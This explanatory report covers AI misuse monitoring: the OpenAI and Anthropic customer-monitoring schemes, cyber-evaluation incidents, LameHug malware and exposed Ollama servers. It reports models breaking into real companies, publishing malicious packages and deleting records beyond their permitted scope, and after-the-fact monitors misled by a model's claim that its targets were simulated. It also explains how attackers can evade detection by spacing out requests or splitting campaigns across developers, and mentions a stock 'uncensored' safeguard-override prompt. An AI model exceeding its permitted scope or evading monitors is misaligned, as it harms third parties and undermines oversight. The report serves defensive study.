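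In a second version, which OpenAI calls "Private Retention with Private Safety Processing", the text stays in encrypted logs on OpenAI's servers and is excluded from human review unless the law requires otherwise. In its documentation as of 23 November, OpenAI reserves the right to require this version for particular customers and models, with written notice. In August, OpenAI had described a version that also stored the text on its own servers, but in which the customer controlled the keys and OpenAI's staff had no copy.

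OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September. By late November, its documentation referred customers to an appendix of that paper for details of private retention.

Under the main version, the customer's storage holds only the exchanges that a classifier referred or the sampling rule selected. Suppose an employee of an OpenAI customer sends ten of the pathogen grower's thirty questions through the company's account. If the classifier refers two and the sample includes one more, the pattern detector can analyze only three. The other seven may look innocent individually but would have made the plan obvious. How much OpenAI misses depends on how readily the classifier refers exchanges and how large the sample is.

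### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

A week before OpenAI's preview, Anthropic defended its retention rule as essential in a risk report. It expected the rule to be unpopular and to hurt its business, especially if competitors did not adopt a similar rule. The day after the preview, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic appeared to confirm reports that his company was working on something similar. According to The Stack, he said the two companies had reached the same conclusion and "the same solution".

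Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September and opened a public beta on 23 November. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic says it designed the scheme with more than 100 companies, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Many of these companies couldn't let outsiders read privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, but had their own staff who were cleared to read them.

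The scheme keeps the 30-day rule, but the customer holds the text. After the model answers, Anthropic's system moves the prompt and answer to the customer's own cloud storage and promptly deletes its temporary copy. The customer controls the encryption keys, the access rules and the log of who has opened what. Unlike OpenAI's main version, this scheme stores all the customer's prompts to covered models and the models' answers, so all ten of the pathogen grower's questions would be there.

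Automated systems then search a rolling window of this traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. In *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Metz reports that Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most capable models, described "occasional 15-minute scans" to Bloomberg. He probably meant that each scan takes 15 minutes, because one that covered only 15 minutes of traffic would miss the slow campaigns the scheme is meant to catch. In September, Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* noted that Anthropic had not said how long the window was. An attacker who knew its length could space out requests to avoid detection.

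When the software finds a pattern, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. This lists the type of harm, the case's status and the IDs of the suspicious conversations, but not their text. According to Abdullahi in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, the customer's security team looks up the conversations in its own storage, decides what to do and reports back to Anthropic. Turow said Anthropic also gets an alert, but without access to the related text. In September, Anthropic had mentioned only an alert to the customer.

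On Amazon Bedrock and on the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud provider runs the monitoring software. Help Net Security reports that the entire data flow stays in the provider's environment, but it's unclear whether that data flow includes the alert to Anthropic. If it does, Anthropic may learn no more about a suspicious Bedrock customer than it did when AWS reviewed the text.

| | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) |
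|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | Customer's cloud storage, or OpenAI's servers under private retention | Customer's cloud storage |
| How much text | Exchanges that a classifier refers or a sampling rule selects, for 30 days | All prompts and answers to covered models, for 30 days |
| Who holds the keys | Customer and OpenAI, if the customer adds its own key | Customer |
| What software reads it | OpenAI's automated systems | Anthropic's automated systems, which AWS or Google runs on its managed service |
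| What the developer receives | Category and severity of an alert | An alert and monitoring metadata, at least on Anthropic's own platforms |
| Who reviews an alert | Customer's staff | Customer's staff, who report back |
| Who can cut off access | OpenAI; the customer, for its own users | Anthropic, or the cloud provider on its managed service; the customer, for its own users |

The table describes the fullest version of Anthropic's scheme. Customers can choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review.

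In August, Gogia said that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the supplier to hold the alert. Anthropic has since moved most of the way to OpenAI's position.

Anthropic doesn't charge for its scheme, and Turow expects the extra storage fees to be "immaterial". The staff time could cost much more. A bank can add Safety Cases to the alerts its security team already handles, but a hospital with two security staff may struggle to investigate them.

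### Temporary exemptions

Anthropic's temporary exemption from retention means that nobody, including the customer, has to store the text. It now covers Fable 5.2 as well as 5 and 5.1. The exemption is for internal use only, so a bank could use it for an analysts' tool, but the study-help application from the earlier example could not use it for a million students.

Anthropic also lets the makers of certain products built on Claude extend the exemption to their own eligible business customers, under terms agreed with Anthropic. For example, a lawyer might put a question to a contract-review tool that sends it on to Claude. Anthropic's classifiers check the question when it arrives, and Anthropic keeps no text. If the tool's maker has promised the law firm not to keep any either, nobody outside the firm can reread the question later.

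Anthropic would then have to rely on its classifier results and whatever the tool's maker tells it about users. If the tool sends a stable code for each lawyer, Anthropic can at least count flags per lawyer, as in the worked example. Otherwise it can count them only for the whole tool, where one person's 12 flags could go unnoticed among thousands.

Anthropic may change or withdraw the exemption, including in response to misuse. This power is useful if its live classifiers detect a problem, but less useful against patterns visible only in stored text.

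The timing could also cause trouble, because the exemption is due to end in December, about five weeks after the beta opened. The beta covers Anthropic's own platform, Claude Platform on AWS, Bedrock and Google Cloud, but not yet Microsoft Foundry. Unless Anthropic extends the exemption or adds Foundry by then, exempt Foundry customers will have to accept ordinary retention, move to another cloud or go back to an older model.

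Neither company's scheme covers consumer accounts. Anthropic already keeps the text from its Free, Pro and Max plans, and OpenAI's zero retention doesn't apply to individual ChatGPT subscriptions. So someone who opens a personal account with a stolen card gets no extra protection from either scheme.

### Software still has to read the text

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, pointed out that promising that employees can't see customer data is weaker than promising that the company's systems can't see it. To search stored text, the developer's software has to decrypt and read it, wherever it is. The article also noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had said exactly what it counts as unsafe, or published an independent audit of its design.

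The objection is correct, and the companies don't really dispute it. OpenAI's promise covers what its "personnel" can see, and Anthropic says that its automated systems analyse the traffic. But the model has to process every prompt to answer it, so the added risk comes from keeping the text for 30 days and from having a second program scan it and report to the developer. A developer could later widen what that program looks for. Even a label without the text can reveal something sensitive. For example, a "biological weapons" alert at a drug company might hint at what its researchers are working on.

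OpenAI's approach is more ambitious. In the abstract of a conference talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the company's Private Stack team, argues that technical guarantees can be stronger and easier to audit than policy alone. One method is confidential computing, in which the processor keeps a program and its data in a protected area that the machine's owner can't read. Another is remote attestation, in which the hardware produces a signed record of which program is running. Customers could check that record before letting the program use their keys.

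On 25 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced tests of Private Inference, a product based on this approach. *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a closed alpha test and compares the method to the one Apple uses for Siri requests in the cloud. Private Inference is meant to hide prompts and answers from OpenAI even while the model processes them. It would complement Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse.

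Attestation can show a customer which program is running, but not whether the program does only what OpenAI says it does. To check that, the customer or an auditor would have to examine the code, and do so again after each update. Developers need to update misuse detectors often, because attackers keep finding new jailbreaks. Tetali lists software updates among the unsolved problems, along with appeals, incidents and which parts of the system a customer has to trust. Gogia also thought the design entirely workable, and said the difficulty was verification.

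If logs are kept in a customer's storage, a court could order the customer to hand them over. Under ordinary zero retention, those logs would not exist. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* found that neither company had said whether a court could also reach the logs through a lawsuit against the developer. In a copyright case brought by the New York Times, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said customers with zero retention were unaffected because it had never had their data.

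### Customers who review their own alerts

Both schemes ask the customer to investigate its own alerts. This should work well when the customer is the victim. A bank whose key has been stolen wants to find the thief, and its staff know which employees normally use Claude overnight. The approach should also work in most cases where an employee is misusing the model or an AI agent has exceeded its instructions.

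A customer that is itself the abuser can mark every alert as a false positive, and the alerts show it which conversations looked most suspicious. A known criminal such as keanu, the seller of the Grok-based hacking chatbot, would have had trouble qualifying for such a scheme, since both companies choose who is eligible. But a criminal could take over an approved company's account, or a state could set up a respectable front company.

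Even then, the developer has some defences. Its live classifiers still run, and it gets at least a category and severity, or an alert, that the customer can't suppress. OpenAI can act on that signal alone. A customer that loses access has a strong reason to share the text to get it back, so the burden of proof falls on the party that has the evidence. OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a customer it suspects of severe misuse, which lets its staff read flagged text. A customer could delete incriminating records from its storage, but OpenAI's index should show that they are missing.

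Anthropic hasn't explained publicly what it does when a customer repeatedly reports that alerts were false. It could compare the customer's answers with the number and severity of its alerts, or require ordinary retention, as it can for customers with the temporary exemption. Publishing such a rule would help, because the worked example suggests that most alerts about honest customers will be false, and a developer that sees only labels can't easily tell whether a customer reporting 12 false positives is telling the truth.

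Companies that sell Claude to others are a harder case than banks. Cognition, which makes an AI software engineer, praised Anthropic's scheme because "customer data and identities never leave our side". That is good for its customers' privacy, but if one of them misuses the product, Cognition has to decide whether to report a paying customer. Anthropic gets an alert either way, but may not be able to tell which of Cognition's customers caused it.

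### Campaigns that use several developers

OpenAI's and Anthropic's schemes each search text from that company's own models, so an attacker who splits a campaign between the two companies' models can stay below both alarm thresholds. If the four hosts in the worked example were four developers, each with a perfect version of one of these schemes, they would catch only 56 per cent of campaigns.

Neither company has said how its scheme would deal with this. OpenAI described no exchange of alerts with other developers, though it wrote that "no AI lab can address emerging risks alone" when explaining why it works with customers and partners. The four hosts could in theory add up their counts, but they would need an agreement to share them and a way to recognise the same person on different services. The schemes may make it harder to recognise that person, because they keep more of the identifying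 information with the customer.

The same problem can arise within one developer's service. Both companies mention attackers who coordinate across accounts. But if an attacker uses API keys stolen from four customers, the text ends up in four separate stores, each with its own encryption keys. Neither company has explained whether its software can search these stores together. If it can't, the developer will have to rely on alerts and metadata to connect the accounts.

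A customer that uses both developers' models can monitor its own staff and systems across both. A bank, for example, can send the alerts from both schemes to its existing security software and compare them with its own network logs. If an employee asks Claude about a weakness in the bank's software on Monday and asks GPT-6 Astra on Thursday how to avoid the bank's security tools, the bank may be the only party that can connect the two questions. It could not connect them if the employee asked the second question from a home computer and a personal account.

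## Partner companies that run or test a model

Before releasing a model, developers often have outside specialists test how well it can hack. The developers usually switch off the classifiers that would block a customer's request, because they want to measure what the model itself can do. The testing partner therefore works with a more dangerous version of the model than ordinary customers get.

In 2026, models from Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into real organisations' systems during tests involving one such partner, Irregular, a security firm based in Tel Aviv. These were failures of containment, not misuse by a customer. The developers intended their models to attack only fictional targets on a closed network. The cases still matter for misuse monitoring because Anthropic had records of its models' break-ins for months before anyone there noticed.

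### What happened in the tests

Anthropic's tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a machine on a fictional company's network and retrieve secret information, called the flag. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. But the test machines were connected to the internet because of what Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes as a misunderstanding with Irregular.

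In one exercise, Irregular gave its fictional company a name that matched a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it in four runs. It extracted credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In a later assessment, Anthropic reported that the model had also deleted records.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry programmers use to install Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the third case, an unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it identified the company as real.

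Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). It entered two using login details it found in public online repositories, and the other by guessing a password. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* adds that the company whose password it guessed had the same name as the fictional company in the exercise. Google and Anthropic may therefore have used the same exercise, though neither has said so.

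Less is known about Meta's case. Gold (2026) reports in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that a Meta spokesperson told CNN that Meta's Muse Spark model had exploited a security vulnerability in another company. The news site The Information, which broke the story, said the model had also changed that company's internal systems. Meta promised a full retrospective but did not say when the break-in happened.

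| Developer and model | Break-in | How and when the developer learned of it | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | From its own transcripts, in August or September | September |
| Anthropic: Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research model | From April | From its own transcripts, on 23 and 24 July | 30 July |
| Google: Gemini | May | From Irregular, in late July | 18 September, after a Wall Street Journal report |
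| Meta: Muse Spark | Date not published | From Irregular, in late July | 5 August, after The Information's report |

The companies describe the cause differently. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Anthropic said that neither company had known about the open connection and that both could have caught it. A correction to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the connection to a misunderstanding between the two. Irregular told reporters that Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" as Anthropic's.

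ETV Bharat and Hindustan Times also link OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to Irregular's tests. This may be a mistake, because the other developers' models used a connection that somebody had left open. The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* explains that OpenAI's models got out of a sealed environment through a previously unknown software flaw.

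### How the developers found out

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own test records, and by 24 July it had found three incidents in 141,006 runs. It notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on 27 July. According to ETV Bharat, Irregular informed all the affected developers in late July, so Google and Meta probably heard within days of Anthropic notifying Irregular.

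Google's models had broken into the three companies about two months earlier. Neither Google nor Anthropic could have learned about the fault from the other's logs. Irregular was the only party that could have connected the cases, because it worked for all three developers, but it had not noticed the fault either. Once Anthropic told Irregular about the fault, Irregular could warn all its clients at once.

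In Anthropic's first search, the AI agent used to find relevant transcripts also missed a set of them. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It contained the January incident, in which the early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software searched for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

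In a letter to Anthropic on 2 September, Representative Greg Casar (2026) complained that the company had not confirmed whether the first three incidents were the only ones. He also argued that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught them. The January case supports him, since it went unnoticed for at least six months and was found only because Anthropic was preparing records for an outside investigator.

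### Who had the evidence

Anthropic probably ran the models itself, though it doesn't say outright who did. It holds the transcripts, including the models' reasoning, and it stopped all cyber evaluations on 23 July, four days before it notified Irregular. Its rules for outside testers are also written for test environments that reach the model through an API. Irregular apparently built the environment in which the models' commands ran. Press coverage doesn't establish whether Google and Meta used the same arrangement.

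If so, Anthropic could follow the break-ins through the commands and results that passed through its service, as it had with the espionage group GTG-1002. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a live monitor would have had plenty of time to intervene. But Anthropic monitored only some high-risk evaluations as they happened. For the rest, it generally ran automated checks on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

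When Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention from paying customers in June, it still had months of unexamined transcripts from models with their safeguards turned off, in which Claude was attacking real companies. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the security work it had begun in April overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

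Network logs from the test machines would have been easier to check than the transcripts. A machine that should contact only the model's API has no reason to contact PyPI, so a basic rule could have flagged the connection without anyone needing to understand the exercise. Anthropic says both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Casar asked whether anyone had collected network logs from these environments and who, if anyone, had to review them. He says Anthropic did not answer when he first asked whether anyone at either company had noticed unusual traffic before 23 July.

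Collecting the logs would not have been enough if nobody acted on them. Casar pointed out that an OpenAI team had noticed its models communicating without authorisation in late May, but had not escalated the matter.

The first two victim organisations that Anthropic reached had not detected the intrusions. PyPI's security system automatically removed the malicious package, but PyPI only learned where it came from when Anthropic got in touch.

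### Whether a monitor can trust the model's account

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to model misbehaviour, partly because Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the internet it could see was simulated. Anthropic later said it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. It now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and were reckless in pursuing the task. It still believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been closed.

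In one experiment, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 partway through the PyPI transcript with altered evidence. When the evidence made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

When Anthropic tested its newer monitoring tools on the old incidents, the live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, and the classifiers that ship with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents from July's report. But a set of monitors that reviewed the model's reasoning afterwards missed the PyPI attack, because they relied on its claim that the targets were simulated. The model's reasoning doesn't affect a log of network connections in this way, so such logs could help a developer monitor its partners' tests.

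Casar objected that outsiders could not evaluate Anthropic's claims about its safeguards while the company withheld the logs. Anthropic has since published the PyPI transcript, so outsiders can check those claims for that incident, but not yet for the others.

Google's reason for not announcing the Gemini break-ins also looks weak in light of these experiments. Google said that its safety checks had worked as intended and that the model had stopped each time before doing further damage. But Gemini was already inside the companies' systems by then. Anthropic's research model also stopped without being told to, yet when Anthropic reran parts of that incident, the model continued the attack in most of the reruns. Gemini stopped all three times, which is better evidence than a single stop, but this doesn't show that Google would have noticed if the model had continued.

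### What a contract with a tester should require

Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which it later described as requirements. Several of them address the July failures directly:

- The test environment has no internet access by default and can connect only to the model's API. The tester verifies this before every evaluation.
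- The tester first has the model try to escape, under close supervision, and confirms that the exercise can be solved. A model that can't reach its assigned target often looks for another one.
- The prompt sets out which targets and actions are allowed. It tells the model not to use the internet, instead of telling it that there is no internet.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run. If the model goes beyond the permitted scope, the monitor ends the exercise and alerts a person.

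The first of these would probably have prevented the break-ins at all three developers. The last matters more when a test needs an internet connection. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its tests, for which the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Closing the network would have defeated the purpose of the test, so only a monitor that had been given the permitted scope could have helped.

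Anthropic's published practices leave it to contracts to settle how long a tester must keep network logs, whether the developer may inspect them, how quickly the tester must report an escape, and how to handle a fault that affects several developers. A tester may owe each client confidentiality, so its contracts should allow it to warn other clients about a shared fault without revealing whose model exposed it. Irregular alerted its clients in July, but a tester with stricter contracts might hesitate to do so.

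Giving the developer full access to an outside tester's logs could, however, reveal the test questions, as ARC Prize feared with its private puzzles. Anthropic's approach, in which the evaluator runs the monitor, reduces this risk. The evaluator could share alerts and a list of outgoing connections but keep the exercises private. The developer would have to trust that the monitor was working, but could test it occasionally by staging an escape.

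A developer can stop a test more easily when it runs the model itself, because it can cut off the partner's API access. If the partner has its own copy, the developer needs a contract requiring the partner to switch the model off on request, as O'Brien and colleagues recommended.

The same questions arise with partners who use an unguarded model for their own security work. Anthropic's vetted customers for Mythos 5 work without its cyber safeguards, and Anthropic says it is developing companion practices for them. Misuse is a more realistic danger here than in a test, because an employee or a thief could choose the targets. An alarm triggered whenever the model attacks a real system would be useless if the partner uses the model to probe its own networks. The monitor would need to distinguish systems the partner owns or has permission to test from all others.

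### Monitoring changes and embedded evaluators

Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models after the incidents and had resumed them under the new practices by 31 August. For its own tests, it built a classifier to detect attempts to escape and unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the command before execution, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of its advanced AI agents. Irregular said it was preparing a white paper on running such tests safely.

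Developers have also begun to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, including whether its monitors cover every place the model runs, which an outsider who sees only the model can't check. Apollo sells monitoring software and has an interest in winning such work, but the Irregular cases support its argument. Testing Opus 4.7 on its own would not have revealed that Anthropic was leaving most of its evaluation transcripts unread.

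On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and internal tools. METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval, although Anthropic can redact limited categories of information, such as customer data and certain details of how its models are built.

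Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and with the consultancy Accenture, the first embedded evaluator it named. Accenture's independence is more doubtful. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

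Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access Altman had promised.

METR is separately investigating Anthropic's four incidents. Its 5 November report on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research did not cover them, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The incident investigation was to run for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information with it.

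Anthropic does not mention METR having similar access to Irregular's staff or network logs. METR should be able to find out what Anthropic's transcripts contained and who was supposed to read them. It may need Irregular's cooperation to learn when the connection was opened and whether anyone at Irregular saw the traffic.

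## Open-weight models on rented and private machines

A developer can require a testing partner by contract to keep logs and to switch a model off on request. It has much less control over people who download an open-weight model, because they agree at most to a licence. They run their copies on machines they own or rent, and the developer receives neither their prompts nor any metadata. It may know how often people have downloaded the files from a site such as Hugging Face, but it can't tell from that count who made further copies or what anyone did with them.

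The developer can't withdraw those copies either. *Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, compares published weights to ordinary software files. People can copy the weights, compress them, train them further and build them into products the developer never hears about. O'Brien and colleagues note that theft has the same effect, because a developer can restrict a model only while it controls access to it. They recommend looking for ways to let outsiders study a model without publishing its weights, and being especially careful with models that advance hacking ability.

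Many people use open-weight models through a cloud company's API, as with gpt-oss on Bedrock, instead of downloading them. DigitalOcean's *AI Data Privacy* says that DigitalOcean never sends customers' data to a model's creator, whereas DeepSeek's data policies apply when customers use DeepSeek's own API. DeepSeek could therefore see a question sent to its own API, but not the same question sent to the same model at DigitalOcean.

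### LameHug

On 10 July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, learned of emails sent to government bodies by someone posing as a ministry representative. The attached ZIP file appeared to hold a PDF but contained a program that CERT-UA calls LameHug in *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector* (2025). CERT-UA linked the attack with moderate confidence to the hacking group APT28. Russian special services control the group, according to *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a notice from CERT-UA's parent agency, SSSCIP.

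Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) calls the same malware PROMPTSTEAL. Google identified it in June and says this was the first time it had seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

The LameHug malware carried descriptions of what the attackers wanted and sent them to a model to be turned into Windows commands, whereas malware usually carries the commands themselves. One prompt was for commands to record the computer's hardware, running programs and network details in a text file, and another was for commands to copy Office, PDF and text documents from the user's folders. The malware ran the model's answers without checking them and sent the collected data to the attackers' server. Some versions posed as an image generator and produced images for the user while stealing files in the background.

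LameHug used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba, through Hugging Face's API. *Analyzing LAMEHUG* (Simonovich, 2025) lists the web address the malware used, which includes the name of another company, Hyperbolic. So Hugging Face probably passed the requests to Hyperbolic, which probably ran the model.

Alibaba had trained the model, but none of these requests went to it. It had no account to close and could not switch off Hyperbolic's copy. If CERT-UA had called Alibaba on the first day, Alibaba could only have passed on the warning.

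Hugging Face and Hyperbolic could do more. Simonovich found that the malware used about 270 Hugging Face tokens, which are access keys like those in the Azure and Bedrock cases. Google thinks they were probably stolen. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* argues that no one has established how LameHug gained access, because Splunk, a maker of security-monitoring software, reported no built-in credentials in its analysis. Intezer also notes that Hugging Face's free tier requires no credit card. Simonovich's case that the malware used existing tokens is more convincing, since he examined the samples and counted the tokens. It's less certain that the attackers stole them, because they could have opened free accounts.

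In either case, Hugging Face could revoke the tokens. If they were built into the malware, an investigator with a copy of it could also have sent them to Hugging Face. Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* describes this as a general weakness of malware with built-in keys.

Detecting LameHug before CERT-UA did would have been harder for either company. A system administrator might ask for the same commands, and neither prompt mentioned theft or Ukraine. If each infected computer sent only a few short requests, spread over 270 tokens, the volume would not have stood out, but the same wording arriving under many tokens, some of it from Ukrainian government networks, might have. A host could detect such repetition by keeping a hash of each prompt instead of the text. This method would also flag beginners who had copied the same example from a programming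 tutorial, so someone would have to review the matches.

After Simonovich published the exact prompts, Hugging Face and Hyperbolic could have searched new traffic for them, but perhaps not old traffic. Hugging Face's *Inference Providers documentation* says the company stores neither requests nor answers when it routes them to another provider. It keeps debugging logs for up to 30 days, without user data or tokens. The page is undated, so the policy may have been different in July 2025, and Hyperbolic may have kept more. Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* argues that AI services used by such malware probably had an audit log to investigate and could have cut off the attackers. Simonovich doesn't say whether Hugging Face or Hyperbolic noticed the requests or took any action.

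The activity could also be observed from the victim's network. Splunk published a rule that raises an alert when a program such as Python or PowerShell looks up the address of Hugging Face's routing service. Such a lookup would be suspicious in a ministry where nobody writes AI software, but in a research laboratory it might be routine and trigger constant alerts. Because the connection is encrypted, the network's owner would know that a program had contacted Hugging Face but not what it had sent.

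Cutting off the model would have stopped this version of LameHug from getting new commands, but it would not have held APT28 back for long. Wiz points out that the attackers could have generated the commands in advance, tested them and put them in the malware, which would also have been more reliable. The code was simple and did little to hide its use of AI, which is part of why Simonovich thinks APT28 was trying out the technique.

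PromptLock, another program discovered that August, did not depend on an outside service. It was ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, though it turned out to be an academic project. According to the security company SonicWall, it used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss:20b model to write its attack scripts. Wiz says the model was local, so no AI company had a log of the requests or a token to revoke. A criminal who copied this design would need a machine able to run the model, which is more trouble than signing up for a free account.

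Researchers can still look for such malware in files that people upload to security services. SentinelLABS's *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild* describes a search through a year of uploads to VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files. The search found over 7,000 samples containing more than 6,000 different API keys, though most were accidental leaks in harmless software. Searching for keys would miss malware that uses a local model without a key. The researchers also searched for prompts, which malware has to carry or fetch wherever the model runs.

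### Exposed Ollama servers

Ollama is a free program for running open-weight models on one's own computer. It normally accepts requests only from that computer, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. Strangers can then run models on the owner's computer, often without paying or entering a password, and often with no log that anyone reads.

SentinelLABS and Censys, a company that scans the internet, spent 293 days looking for these exposed servers and published the results in January 2026. They recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts in 130 countries. Their data included which models were installed on each host and which functions the server advertised.

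The total overstates how many hosts were available at any moment. The researchers saw 36 per cent of the hosts only once. About 23,000 hosts, or 13 per cent, appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76 per cent of the observations. Some computers may also have been counted more than once, because a home internet connection can change its address.

Other counts are much lower. In September 2025, researchers at Cisco Talos used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to find 1,139 exposed Ollama servers. insecurestack reports in *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* that the same query found over 25,000 in April 2026. The author thinks Shodan had become better at recognising the servers, but not by enough to explain the whole increase. A single search also finds fewer servers than ten months of scanning, which picks up machines that were online only briefly.

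SentinelLABS had trouble establishing who was responsible for the servers. When it sorted them by type of network, 56 per cent were on telecom networks, which include home internet providers. Under broader categories, large cloud companies and telecom or residential networks each accounted for 32 per cent. Between 16 and 19 per cent were unclassified, depending on the method. A cloud company can shut down a rented machine or contact the customer. An internet provider may be able to identify a household, but SentinelLABS doubts that security teams have the contractual or legal power to make the household shut down the server.

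A scan can show that a server would accept a stranger's request, but not what people have asked it, so none of this proves that anybody misused the servers. About 48 per cent of the hosts advertised tool calling, which lets a model run code or contact other systems if somebody has connected it to them. Tool calling makes an intrusion more dangerous, but legitimate owners use it too. The most direct sign of intent was a standard "uncensored" prompt telling the model to ignore its safeguards, which appeared on at least 201 hosts (roughly one in 900). SentinelLABS considers this count a minimum because it could read only prompts that the servers made visible. Some owners who used the prompt may have only wanted adult fiction.

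The evidence that attackers look for such servers is better. GreyNoise, a company that studies internet scanning, set up decoy Ollama servers and recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. In one campaign, attackers tried to make the servers connect to machines they controlled. But one attacker can start thousands of sessions, and we can't infer from attacks on decoys how many of the 175,108 hosts had been used without permission.

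If the pathogen grower from earlier sections found an exposed server in a stranger's house, they could send it all thirty questions. Only the owner could read them, and the owner probably wouldn't know that anyone else was using the machine. Tracing the traffic would lead investigators to the owner's address. SentinelLABS warns that criminals could use home servers this way to make their activity look like that of an ordinary household.

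The survey also misses every private server whose owner kept Ollama's default setting. It would not count a careful person who runs a model at home, so the number of exposed servers is a poor measure of how many people use open-weight models where nobody can observe them.

### What a compute provider can observe

A person without suitable hardware can rent a machine and install a model on it. The renter is then the host, even though someone else owns the machine.

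The compute provider knows which machine the customer rents and, if the sign-up details are true, whom it bills. It can record chip hours (the number of chips multiplied by the time the customer has them). It can often measure the machine's power use, which rises when the chips are busy. It can also see when data enters and leaves the machine, how much, and the network addresses at the other end.

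If the pathogen grower rented a machine for an evening and installed a 32-billion-parameter model, the size LameHug used, the provider would have the same records as if a student had tested a chatbot. The provider could see a download of roughly 16 gigabytes from Hugging Face, which is about the model's size when compressed to 4 bits per parameter. Thirty questions and their answers might then add 200 kilobytes of encrypted traffic. The bill would show one or two chips rented for four hours, and the power readings would rise briefly with each answer.

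Providers can detect some kinds of hacking more easily. If an AI agent on a rented machine scans thousands of companies' networks, the provider can see the connections and may get complaints from the targets, just as it would if the attacker used an ordinary hacking program. A question about growing a pathogen produces no such traffic. Large operations are also easier to notice than small ones, because a chatbot service for thousands of criminals needs many chip hours and exchanges data with many customers.

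The provider could technically learn more. Customers usually rent a virtual machine, which is a share of a physical computer that the provider divides using software called a hypervisor. The provider could use the hypervisor to copy a virtual machine's memory and search it for prompts. It would need another method to inspect a "bare metal" machine, which is a whole physical computer rented out without a hypervisor. Providers don't normally inspect either kind of machine, and few customers would put business data on them if they did.

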